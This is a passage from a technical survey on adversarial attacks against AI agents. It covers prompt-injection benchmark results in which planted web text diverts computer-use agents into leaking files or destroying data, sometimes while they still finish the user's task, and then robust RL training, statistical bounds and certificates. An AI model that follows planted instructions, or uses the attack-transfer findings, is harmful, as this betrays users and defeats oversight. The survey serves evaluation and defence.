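| *WASP* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7 |
| *WASP* | o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19 |
| *RedTeamCUA* | GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72 |
| *RedTeamCUA* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67 |

The last column roughly indicates how well an attacker can predict the result once the agent has been fooled. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the value was 7 in one benchmark and 67 in the other, so it can't be a fixed property of the model. Anyone who used the value from one benchmark to estimate the other would have been badly wrong.

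The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference. On the forum in *RedTeamCUA*, GPT-4o tried to leak the user's files in 88.3 percent of the relevant tests but never succeeded, because leaking a file there took several steps. When the goal was to damage data, which often took a single command, GPT-4o tried in 95.2 percent of tests and succeeded in 90.5 percent. A diverted agent may therefore be most predictable when the attacker's goal is simple and destructive.

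An attack's success also depends on where the agent starts. When Liao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 selected high-risk tasks, it completed the attacker's task every time if they started it at the planted text, but only half the time if it had to find the page on its own.

Diverting an agent more often may not help the attacker. In *WASP*, hiding the attacker's instruction in a web address diverted o1 in 97.6 percent of tests, compared with 73.8 percent for plain text. But o1 completed the attacker's task less often with the hidden instruction, in 9.5 percent of tests (4 completions) compared with 23.8 percent (10 completions) for plain text. These counts are small, so the difference could be partly chance.

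### What diverted agents did instead

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after seeing the planted text served the attacker, though it sometimes returned to the user's task afterwards. It also often became confused and did something irrelevant while its written reasoning showed that it was still trying to carry out the attacker's instruction. In those cases, reading its reasoning would have revealed its aim but not its next action.

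An agent that an attack diverts can still complete the user's task. The percentages for o1 correspond to 72 diversions and 14 completions of the attacker's task in 84 tests. o1 also completed the user's task in 59 tests, including at least 47 in which the attack diverted it. In those tests, a user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four out of five benchmarks relied mainly on yes-or-no tests of success, which miss the outcomes in between. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes an example from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, an established benchmark of agents that call tools. If the agent tries to follow the attacker's request but sends the money to the wrong account, the benchmark records this off-target response as a failed attack, even though a real user would have lost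 the money.

A score of zero can also mean that the agent did nothing. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default instructions, but often because it put off payments whose details were incomplete. To test its resistance properly, the researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification.

Scoring errors can be larger than the effects under study. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored one set of recordings in two ways. The attack succeeded in 21.7 percent of cases if any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted, but in 1.2 percent if the agent also had to use it with the right details. Another fault kept 91 percent of the planted texts from reaching the agent, yet each still counted as a trial. Outsiders can't always check for such faults. Developers describe their injection tests in *system cards*, the safety reports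 that accompany new models, but Evtimov and colleagues note that many of these tests are not public.

### Whether stronger models fail less often but more competently

Evtimov and colleagues call the low completion rates in *WASP* "security through incompetence". They expected this protection to weaken as agents improved, and the results for later models in *RedTeamCUA* suggest that it has. Liao and colleagues examined how the 50 selected tasks went when each agent had to navigate to the planted text on its own.

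| Model | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Tried and failed | Stopped suddenly | Recognised the attack | Completed attacker's task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

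Claude 3.7 Sonnet pursued the attacker's task to success or failure in 32 cases and succeeded in 25. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 38 of 39 such cases, and Opus 4.6 in all 25. Opus 4.6 also recognised half the attacks and kept to the user's task, so it pursued the attacker's task less often than Opus 4.5 but completed it at least as reliably when it did. The numbers are small, and Liao and colleagues chose the tasks that had worked best against older agents. The table row for Sonnet 4.5 accounts for only 47 of its 50 cases.

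Newer models don't fully explain the trend. Operator, an older computer-use agent from OpenAI, was tested in a version that proceeded as if the user had approved every step. That version completed the attacker's task in 21 of the 23 cases in which it tried to. With Operator's normal checks, which pause for a person's decision, only 5 of the 50 attacks succeeded.

It is less clear whether stronger models are harder to divert. Across the full *RedTeamCUA* benchmark, the diversion rate fell from 74.4 percent for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 64.4 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the rate at which the agent completed the attacker's task rose from 31.2 to 42.9 percent. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which puts the planted instructions in what the agent sees on screen, the newer model was much easier to divert. On a copy of a shopping site, its diversion rate was 47.8 percent, up from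 5.6 percent for the older model, and completion rose from 4.4 to 31.7 percent. The newer model did not finish a larger share of the planted tasks it attempted, so completion rose because it was diverted more often. In *WASP*, attacks diverted o1 more often than any other model tested, even though its training was meant to make it rank a user's request above text from a web page.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports broader evidence from a public competition, in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and also concealed it, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those above. Together, the experiments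 suggest that training largely determines whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions, and ability determines how much of the attack it then completes.

The competition also showed that tests on a vulnerable model are a poor way to predict which attacks will work on a robust one. Attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones, while attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. The paper suggests that robust and vulnerable models fail in different ways.

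## Measuring how predictable the response is

Most of the tests described so far report a score or a success rate. To predict what a deceived agent will do, an evaluator also needs a record of its behaviour in every run, including runs where the attack failed.

### A test that records behaviour

Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the intended response precisely enough for a stranger to check it against a recording. For example, "the robot leaves" is too vague, but "the robot goes through the east door within 60 seconds" can be checked. Many of the attack objectives described earlier don't specify such a response, so the evaluator has to. The evaluator should also list the responses that count as harmful, such as touching a person, because a surprising outcome is easy to excuse afterwards.

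Next, the evaluator runs the agent from each starting situation once with the manipulation and once without it, using the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events. A third run with a random disturbance of the same size tests whether any disturbance would have worked as well. The undisturbed run is needed because an agent may do what the attacker wants anyway, as OpenVLA sometimes did with no patch in view. Once the manipulated agent takes a different action, the paired runs increasingly diverge, so a single pair is weak evidence.

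Physical machines can't repeat an episode exactly. Fan and colleagues tested their attack in simulation and on a small wheeled robot. They ended each session on the track with runs without an attack and compared results within sessions. Because those runs always came last, a draining battery, for example, could have affected the comparison. Mixing runs with and without an attack in random order would reduce that risk.

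The evaluator then sorts the manipulated runs into three categories. In the examples, the attacker wants to send a robot through the east door.

| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The written response, with no listed harm | Leaves by the east door after 40 seconds |
| Harmless off-target | Anything else, with no listed harm | Freezes, or leaves by the west door |
| Harmful off-target | Any listed harm, whatever else happens | Hits a worker on the way to the east door |

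Whoever sorts the runs should not know which ones included the manipulation. Runs in which the victim carried on as normal belong in the harmless category but should also be counted separately, because a victim that ignores one attack may respond differently to a stronger one. A defender can use the same categories but will often consider the intended response harmful too.

The evaluator should report the number of runs in each category and describe the worst runs individually, alongside the average. If there are too many to describe, the evaluator can report the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over the worst 5 percent of runs, or another chosen share. Suppose an agent earns 100 points in each of 95 runs and loses 500 in each of the other five. Its average return is 70, but its conditional value at risk for the worst 5 percent is −500.

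### What the return leaves out

Fan and colleagues designed their attack to make controllers break safety limits, and judging it by the return alone would have made the most dangerous attack look like the mildest. In a driving simulator, the car's average return was 257 without an attack and between 247 and 256 under attack, depending on the size of the disturbance. But the largest disturbance raised the average number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode. In a drone task, as the disturbance grew, the return under attack rose from 829 to 964 and violations rose from about 9 to 256 in episodes of up to 300 steps.

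A safety score is an improvement, but it depends on what its designers chose to count. In the driving simulator, the score counted only speeding. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode but added nothing to the score.

On the physical robot, the score was the share of a segment's 300 steps in which the robot either broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. The attack sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 segments, with a median survival of 93 steps. A robot that left the track after 93 steps would score 69 percent from the remaining steps alone, close to the reported average of 65 percent. The score therefore mainly reflects how early the robot left the track, and would be the same whether it left slowly or at high speed. A different attack mainly reduced the robot's throttle and sent it off the track in only 3 of 10 segments.

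In a driving simulator, Xiao and colleagues split the return into the reward for progress and the penalty for collisions, to distinguish a car that has stopped from one that has crashed. They found that one of their attacks caused a significant number of crashes compared with the one-step method of Huang and colleagues.

### What two benchmarks from 2026 record

*RoAd-RL* compares attacks and defences on six agents, which learned either to land a spacecraft or to drive on a highway in simulation. It tests 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence over 600 episodes each. Its score is the area under the curve of return against disturbance size, divided by the area for the same agent without attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

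Without a defence, the worst score among the competent landing agents was 0.59, while no highway agent fell below 0.96. Some defences did more damage than the attacks. One landing agent scored at least 0.79 under every attack without a defence, but about −2 with a detector that replaced suspicious observations. Temporal smoothing, which averages recent observations, raised the worst landing score from 0.59 to 0.75. But it cut the score of one highway agent from 1.00 to about 0.54, although the attacks had hardly affected that agent. *RoAd-RL* describes smoothing as consistently strong, even though its own results table includes this drop.

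It is hard to infer behaviour from these scores. Another highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence in the table. It may be very robust, or it may have learned to act the same way whatever it sees, and a list of its actions would show which. A third landing agent, which had learned the task poorly, scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. Small disturbances happened to help it, while larger ones made its performance collapse, and the area under the curve averages the two effects.

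The *RoAd-RL* software can also calculate conditional value at risk, how often episodes end early, and safety violations, but the published results table contains only the normalised return.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents that use a *world model*, a learned internal simulation of how the scene will change. They tested the agents on 20 simulated tasks, including opening a window with a robot arm and balancing a pole, with 20 runs for each condition. The main measure was again the average return across disturbance sizes, or the average success rate for the robot-arm tasks.

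The most robust agent scored 0.82 on the control tasks under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five types of attack. Its overall average in the results table, 0.45, includes the random noise score. Without that score, the average is 0.38.

The most damaging type of attack varied across the 80 combinations of agent and task. Disturbances that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32 of them, disturbances that made it indecisive in 28, and disturbances that pushed it directly away from its normal choice of action in only 12. An evaluator who tried only the last of these, the obvious attack, would usually have missed the worst case.

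In a smaller experiment on four tasks, attacking the first half of an episode generally did more harm than attacking the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory after the attack stops. Part of the effect could be physical, since a robot that falls early has to get back up. The return can't distinguish these explanations, but recordings of the robot's posture might.

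*ARB4WM* includes a tool for replaying normal and attacked runs side by side, and an analysis, covering a single frame of one task, of which parts of the image influence the agent's action. Both benchmarks are useful for comparing how much performance different agents lose, but their published results don't classify what the agents did.

### Testing on a stand-in

An attacker who can't test on the victim has to use a surrogate. The surrogate may differ from the victim in training data, network design, sensors, software version or surroundings, and any of these differences can change the response.

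*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) measured how an attack's effect depends on the amount of data used to train the surrogate, an imitation of the victim. The victims were agents that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The attacker recorded a victim's behaviour, trained the surrogate on it, and computed disturbances that changed the surrogate's action. The table shows how many times per 500-step episode the same disturbances changed the victim's action.

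| Victim's training algorithm | 5,000 recorded observations | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

At best, the attack changed the victim's action on only 35 percent of steps. The cart can only go left or right, so every changed action was the one the attacker wanted. A victim with more options might have switched to an action the attacker didn't want.

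In another experiment in the same paper, the attacker used each imitation to decide when to disturb the victim, and Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every disturbance produced the intended action. Under that assumption, even the poorest imitations let the attacker reduce the victim's score by at least 477 of a possible 500 points, with about 6 to 11 disturbances per episode. A thousand observations were therefore enough to learn when to attack, but far too few to make the attack work on the DQN victim when disturbances could fail.

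The way an attacker trains the surrogate can matter more than its design. In the driving simulator, Xiao and colleagues found that surrogates trained to imitate the victim produced stronger attacks than surrogates trained independently on the same task, even when the imitations' network design differed from the victim's. But to train the imitations, they needed the values the victim's network assigned to each possible action, which an attacker would be unlikely to be given.

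Even among similarly trained agents, the harm a disturbance does to other agents can depend on which agent it was prepared on. The four agents in *ARB4WM* had the same training budget and model size. On a reaching task, disturbances prepared on one of them lowered the others' scores by about 0.76 of the maximum on average, while disturbances prepared on another lowered them by about 0.55. An attacker with only one agent to prepare disturbances on would not know which drop to expect.

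Fan and colleagues' attack method learns from recordings what a safe controller avoids, then looks for disturbances that push the victim towards it. Recordings of a different controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim; the median ratio between the resulting violations was 1.03. In one task where violations were rare, the method produced a working attack from another controller's recordings but not from the victims' own.

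On the physical robot, attacks succeeded less often when they used a surrogate than when they used the victim's internals. Fan and colleagues' attack sent the robot off the track in 17 of 19 segments with the surrogate and in 5 of 5 with the internals. An attack that only tried to change the victim's action as much as possible did so in 4 of 10 with the surrogate and 5 of 5 with the internals. Attacks aimed at a feature of the task, such as the edge of the safe region, may transfer better than attacks aimed at the network's output. But these counts include any departure from the track, so they don't show whether the surrogate would have left at the same place or speed.

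The researchers did not test transfer to a different task or to a robot that moves differently. A surrogate may also have a sharper camera than the victim and respond to a pattern that the victim's camera would blur. Updates to the victim can also make it respond differently from the surrogate, as they did for an early attack on KataGo.

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests how much a robot's body and surroundings can affect its behavior. They left a simulated hopping robot's policy unchanged and altered its body's mass and inertia by up to 10 percent, searching for changes that would make it fail in a chosen way, such as turning over. The changes they found brought the robot within 0.0017 of the target state, compared with 1.89 for random changes. Two machines with identical software can therefore behave very differently, though differences that nobody chose to cause harm will usually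 have less effect.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an evaluator runs n manipulated episodes and sees no harmful response. If the true rate of harmful responses is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n runs produces a harmful response, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 3/n. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. With 375 clean runs, the bound is 3/375, or 0.8 percent. The true rate may still be above zero, since an agent that responds harmfully to one in 500 manipulations would produce no harmful responses in 375 runs almost half the time.

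*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement-learning policies at a lower confidence level. It finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to conclude, with 90 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 percent. The table shows the strongest claim about the failure rate that a record without failures could support at 95 percent confidence, for the numbers of runs in the experiments above and for two larger tests.

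| Clean runs | Upper bound | Test with this many runs |
|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 45% | Fan and colleagues, physical robot with random disturbance |
| 20 | 14% | Zhang and colleagues, each condition |
| 50 | 5.8% | Fan and colleagues, each simulated condition |
| 120 | 2.5% | *RoAd-RL*, each combination at one disturbance size |
| 375 | 0.8% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

A single harmful response in 375 runs raises the bound to about 1.3 percent, and the evaluator would then need about 590 runs in total to support a rate below 0.8 percent. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while the target still looks achievable. This saves effort, but repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look favorable makes the actual confidence lower than stated, unless the calculation accounts for the repeated checks.

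Whether a 0.8 percent rate of harmful responses is low enough depends on how much damage one such response would do and how often the attacker repeats the manipulation. At that rate, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 55 percent chance of causing at least one harmful response.

The runs also have to be independent. If 375 runs consist of 25 repeats in each of 15 scenes, and the scene alone determines whether the agent responds harmfully, the evaluator has effectively run 15 trials, and the upper bound is 18 percent.

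Published figures often leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's from a set of tasks with 30 attempts each. Google's report on its Gemini model counted a challenge as solved after one success in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as n in a formula that assumes independent trials. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of runs or the rounding rule, the event may still have occurred in some runs.

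A lack of observed harm is also weak evidence of safety if researchers didn't search thoroughly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, in how many patients and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of agents, since a 30-second test would miss a robot that attacks after ten minutes of confusion.

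Evaluators can make rare harm easier to detect by recording near misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if a harmful response is rare enough, finding no harm in a test of practical size is not informative evidence of safety. But the rate depends on what counts as harm, and a stricter rule that includes borderline cases may raise it enough for a test to detect. For an armed machine, an evaluator could count aiming at a person as well as firing, which would probably reveal a tendency to attack in fewer runs.

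### When the real system is out of reach

The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies such guarantees for agents doing multi-step tasks, warns that they rest on assumptions audits do not test, including those about whether results carry over to other conditions. A new attack also changes the conditions, which is why retrained versions of KataGo could beat known adversaries and still lose to new ones.

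An attacker can rarely run hundreds of trials on an adversary's system, because each one may reveal the method, prompt an update or provoke the harmful response the attacker wanted to rule out. Recordings of the system's normal work, like those Fan and colleagues used, can help to build an attack, but they don't show how the system behaves under manipulation. The attacker therefore has to test on a surrogate. The research organisation RAND has studied how much such an attacker loses by knowing little about the real system, in the case of military target recognition.

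Doubt about the surrogate can easily outweigh the statistical uncertainty. Suppose an attacker has seen 375 clean runs and takes the surrogate's harmful rate to be 0.8 percent. The attacker thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the real system behaves like the surrogate, and fears that it otherwise responds harmfully 20 percent of the time. The overall chance of a harmful response is

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.7%

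Even if a million more clean runs brought the surrogate's rate down to almost zero, the overall chance would still be 2 percent. To reduce it further, the attacker would need evidence about the real system.

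## Limiting the response through training and certification

Unlike attackers and outside evaluators, developers can change the agent before anyone deceives it. They can train it to react less to manipulated inputs, and they can sometimes prove a limit on how much a manipulation can reduce the agent's return. Neither the training nor the proof necessarily limits the harm the agent does to others.

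### Penalising different actions for similar inputs

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced a widely used smoothness penalty. The developer adds a term to the training loss that grows when a small change to the input would change the policy's action probabilities:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over visited states s of max D(π(· | s), π(· | s̃)), with s̃ within ε of s

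D measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and λ is the weight of the penalty. One choice for D is the *total variation distance* D_TV, the largest difference between the two sets in the probability of any action or group of actions.

The penalty has a theoretical justification, since this distance limits the return an attack can cost. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected a constant in the original bound and obtained

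J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × average D_TV

Here J is the expected return, π_wc is the policy under the most damaging permitted attack, and R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. Returns must then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is uninformative once the average distance reaches 0.01. The bound helps explain why the penalty works but will seldom give a useful number.

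The distance itself is more useful for predicting behaviour. If it is at most 0.01 in a given state, no permitted disturbance in that state can raise the probability of opening fire by more than one percentage point. However, training reduces the distance only on average. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire and Nguyen, 2023) reports that such penalties make attacks succeed less often, but that performance drops significantly when one succeeds.

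Developers usually choose λ by trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum acceptable return under attack and adjusting λ during training according to whether the policy meets it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a variant by Yamabe and colleagues that applies the penalty most strongly early in the episode.

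### Training against an attacker

A developer can also train the agent while an attacker disturbs it. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual aim, which amounts to

max over π, min over ξ in B, of E[return of π under attack ξ]

where B is the set of permitted attacks. To approximate this, a developer can train an attacker by reinforcement learning to minimise the agent's return, train the agent against it, and repeat. This takes many extra episodes, which smoothness penalties avoid.

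The attack's strength is hard to choose, because the agent can't do the task and learns nothing if the attack is too strong, and doesn't become robust if it is too weak. Schott and colleagues trained a simulated running robot against attacks of fixed strength, and each agent coped well with the strength it had trained on but poorly with much weaker or stronger attacks.

They therefore adjusted the strength to the situation. Let Q be the best return the agent can still expect after taking action a in state s. The attack must leave

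Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

so that a share α of the gap between the worst case and normal conditions stays within reach. In practice a trained network estimates these values. With α = 0.6, the robot did better at every attack strength tested than robots trained with randomly chosen strengths, and it also did better without an attack. The main results cover one type of robot and three training runs per setting.

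### Four robots on a small grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combined smoothness penalties with training under attack. Four simulated robots had 64 steps to reach separate goals on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. Each robot observed the 5-by-5 area around itself as three layers of zeros and ones, which marked obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. It could wait or move one cell. All four used the same network, which Ahmed had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

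Ahmed then trained the network further with disturbances in 30 percent of the examples and two penalties:

loss = PPO loss + β E[D_KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + u))] + κ E[max D_KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + δ))]

Here u is random noise and δ is the disturbance within 0.15 that changes the policy most. Ahmed computed the training attacks against a frozen copy of the original network, because attacks computed against the network as it trained had quickly made it almost deterministic. Ahmed kept the version that did best under attack in validation tests, even if another did better on clean inputs.

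Another training method added a term that trains the network to choose the same action when random noise disturbs its input. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals. Of the 21 test settings, ten had deliberate attacks and eleven had random sensor faults, with 30 episodes each.

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
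| With attacks and penalties | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| With the noise term as well | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Noise term applied afterwards, by imitation | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

The last row shows how the same idea can fail. Ahmed trained a new network to imitate the robust one under noise, but the new network reached situations that weren't in the recordings of the robust network.

The 2.5 percent figure should be treated with caution. Ahmed attributes it to a one-step attack with ε = 0.20. A ten-step attack of the same size would normally do at least as much damage, yet the ordinary network still scored 72.5 percent under it, even in the worst of five attempts. Ahmed doesn't explain the discrepancy. Under the ten-step attack, the network with the noise term scored 82.5 percent at ε = 0.20. At ε = 0.30, it scored 75.8 percent and the ordinary network scored 42.5 percent. These gains are smaller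 than the gain under the one-step attack, but probably more reliable. The results for the noise term come from three fine-tuning runs, but the networks in the first two rows were each trained only once.

Ahmed also shows one episode under the one-step attack, with the same map, starting places and goals for each network. The robots moved erratically with the ordinary network and reached only one of the four goals. They reached all four with either of the two successful recipes. The erratic movement looks like incompetent failure, but one episode can't show how common it was. Ahmed doesn't report collisions, so the study provides little evidence about the danger to anyone sharing the floor with the robots.

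### Certifying a lower bound on return

A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push performance below a stated value. Many certificates apply to a *smoothed* policy, which adds random noise to each observation before choosing an action. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's disturbance, the agent receives almost the same range of inputs with or without the attack.

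Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certified a measure that counts bad outcomes more heavily than the average does:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero

When β is close to zero, U is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance, so unpredictable returns lower it. The method has four steps:

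1. Run the smoothed policy without an attack and record the returns.
2. Calculate how far an attack of total size ε can shift the probabilities of the noisy observations. If size means the sum of the absolute changes, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Find the lowest U that any shift of that size could produce. This reduces to a convex optimisation problem with two variables.
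4. Lower the result to allow for the limited number of runs, so that the bound holds with 99 percent confidence.

The limit ε applies to the total disturbance over an episode, measured as Euclidean distance. A disturbance of 0.1 at each of 100 steps therefore totals 0.1 × √100 = 1, the largest limit Li and colleagues tested. Their derivation assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. They cite an earlier proof that attackers can be reduced to this form when the certificate covers average return, but only assume it for their own measure.

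The bounds may be loose. With σ = 0.05, the noise level in Li and colleagues' spacecraft-landing test, the formula in step 2 gives 0.38 for ε = 0.05 and 0.95 for ε = 0.2. At 0.95, the proof has to allow for almost any outcome. For disturbances measured by Euclidean distance, they use a different formula that they call "provably tight", but that description applies to only one step of the proof. They didn't compare the final bounds with returns under real attacks, so the gap between the two is unknown.

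They also found that training the agent to avoid risk raised the certified bounds up to a point and then lowered them. In a machine-repair task, a cautious policy repaired the machine earlier, so misreading the wear was less likely to change its decision. An overcautious policy wasted money on early repairs.

### What a bound on return permits

The hypothetical machine described earlier gets 0 for holding its position, −1 for withdrawing and −5 for opening fire. A certificate that its average return will be at least −1 allows the machine to withdraw every time, or to hold its position in 80 percent of runs and open fire in the other 20 percent. Both behaviors have an average return of −1, but they differ greatly in how much they harm other people.

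A risk-averse certificate would help here. With β = −1, requiring U to be at least −1 limits engagement to about 1.2 percent of runs while still allowing the machine to withdraw every time. This works only because the machine's payoff is lower for engaging than for withdrawing. If the payoff for engaging were at least as high, neither certificate would limit how often the machine fired.

*CORE-RL* bounds the rate of failures as well as the return. It counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If only one of these counted, an agent could avoid failure by ending every episode immediately, or by reaching its goal while routinely breaking safety limits. The bound covers random noise, so an attacker who chooses the disturbance could cause more failures than the bound allows.

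Other certificates limit actions. A method called CROP, which Li and colleagues describe, calculates how large a disturbance must be before it can change a smoothed policy's choice in a given state. Ahmed used a similar calculation,

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability that the policy chooses its favourite action under noise. The average radius for the network with the noise term was 0.141. But each robot's input has 75 values, and shifting all of them by 0.20 gives a disturbance of size 0.20 × √75 ≈ 1.73, about 12 times the certified radius.

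Software can also calculate upper and lower limits on a network's action probabilities that hold for every input within ε of a given one. Andam and colleagues use such limits in training, but they could also serve as a safety check. If the upper limit on firing is 0.1 percent in every state a machine reaches, it has at most a 5 percent chance of firing over 50 steps. Checking every state it could reach is difficult.

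For unsafe states, *CORE-RL* cites work on *barrier certificates*, which use a mathematical function to separate safe states from unsafe ones and can bound the probability of crossing between them. These certificates typically require access to the policy's internals or someone who can construct the function.

### The price of robustness

Ahmed's successful recipes reduced ordinary performance by less than one percentage point. Adding the noise that the certificate requires had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate without an attack to about 65 percent. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the network without the noise, although the certificate doesn't apply in that case.

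Preparing for the worst case can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. When Schott and colleagues planned for strong attacks on an agent's movement in a small grid world, the resulting policy avoided the path to its goal. Belaire and Nguyen likewise warn that maximising the worst-case return can be extremely conservative. Such caution may be acceptable for a robot in a corridor, but it is dangerous if it makes a car stop on a motorway.

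A smoothness penalty can also suppress differences that matter. If a soldier and a civilian produce sensor readings within ε of each other, the penalty encourages the agent to treat them alike.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

All these methods assume that an attacker changes the readings by at most ε, but a real attacker may exceed that limit. In Ahmed's grid, a wall has the value 1 and an empty cell 0. An attacker limited to ε = 0.20 can raise an empty cell's value to 0.2, but making the sensor report a wall there changes the value by 1. An opponent that misleads the agent through its behaviour doesn't alter the readings at all.

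Ahmed replies that small limits match many real sensor errors, and that a policy that survives the worst small disturbance tends to survive random faults too. The test results broadly support this, but someone who chooses where to put a false wall can do more harm than a random fault.

Developers can vary the attacks during training by adjusting their strength, as Schott and colleagues did, or by using a pool of different attackers. This should keep the agent from learning to resist only one attack, but *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) notes that new or more general attackers still succeed against agents trained on known ones. The retrained Go programs were also vulnerable to new attackers.

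Varied opponents are harder to produce when the agent is supposed to cooperate. An adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score can simply sabotage the task, and the partner learns nothing because no response would help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore require the adversary to be rational, in the sense that its policy must be the best response to some possible partner:

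maximise O(π₁, π₂) over π₂, where π₂ is a best response to some π₁′

O is the adversary's objective, such as a low score for the victim π₁. To enforce the condition, they train the adversary only to earn reward with a practice partner, the *manipulator*. The manipulator learns to behave so that an adversary who adapts to it will do badly with the victim. If θ and θ_M are the parameters of the adversary and the manipulator, and U is the adversary's return, a simplified update is

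θ′ = θ + ∇U(θ, θ_M), then θ_M ← θ_M + ∇O(θ′)

with the second gradient taken with respect to θ_M, through the adversary's learning step.

In a cooperative cooking game, this *rational policy gradient* produced an adversary that cut a victim's score from 240 to 4.6. The victim's strategy relied on both players moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained against a rational adversary averaged 0.72 and 0.88 under two kinds of rational attack, while one trained against an unrestricted adversary scored zero. An agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.16 and 0.96, so it was vulnerable only to the first attack.

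Every agent in the coin game scored zero against an unrestricted adversary, which refused to collect coins. A hostile attacker may well do the same. In a zero-sum game, the rationality condition makes no difference because harming the victim is already rational. The method requires the developer to guess what the opponent wants. It suits opponents who share some interests with the agent, such as an attacker who wants an armed machine to withdraw and would suffer if it opened fire.

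## Choosing a fallback for corrupted or unfamiliar inputs

Training an agent to resist manipulation works best when the manipulation is small. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence that adds random noise to the victim's input. The defence improved performance under attack by an average of 61 percent with a disturbance limit of 0.05, but by only 15 percent with a limit of 0.2. Against larger disturbances, a system needs to notice that its input is unreliable and switch to a *fallback*, a behaviour its builders chose beforehand.

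Detecting a bad input and responding to it are separate problems. In the *RoAd-RL* results described earlier, replacing suspicious observations harmed one landing agent far more than the attacks did.

### Signs of a bad input

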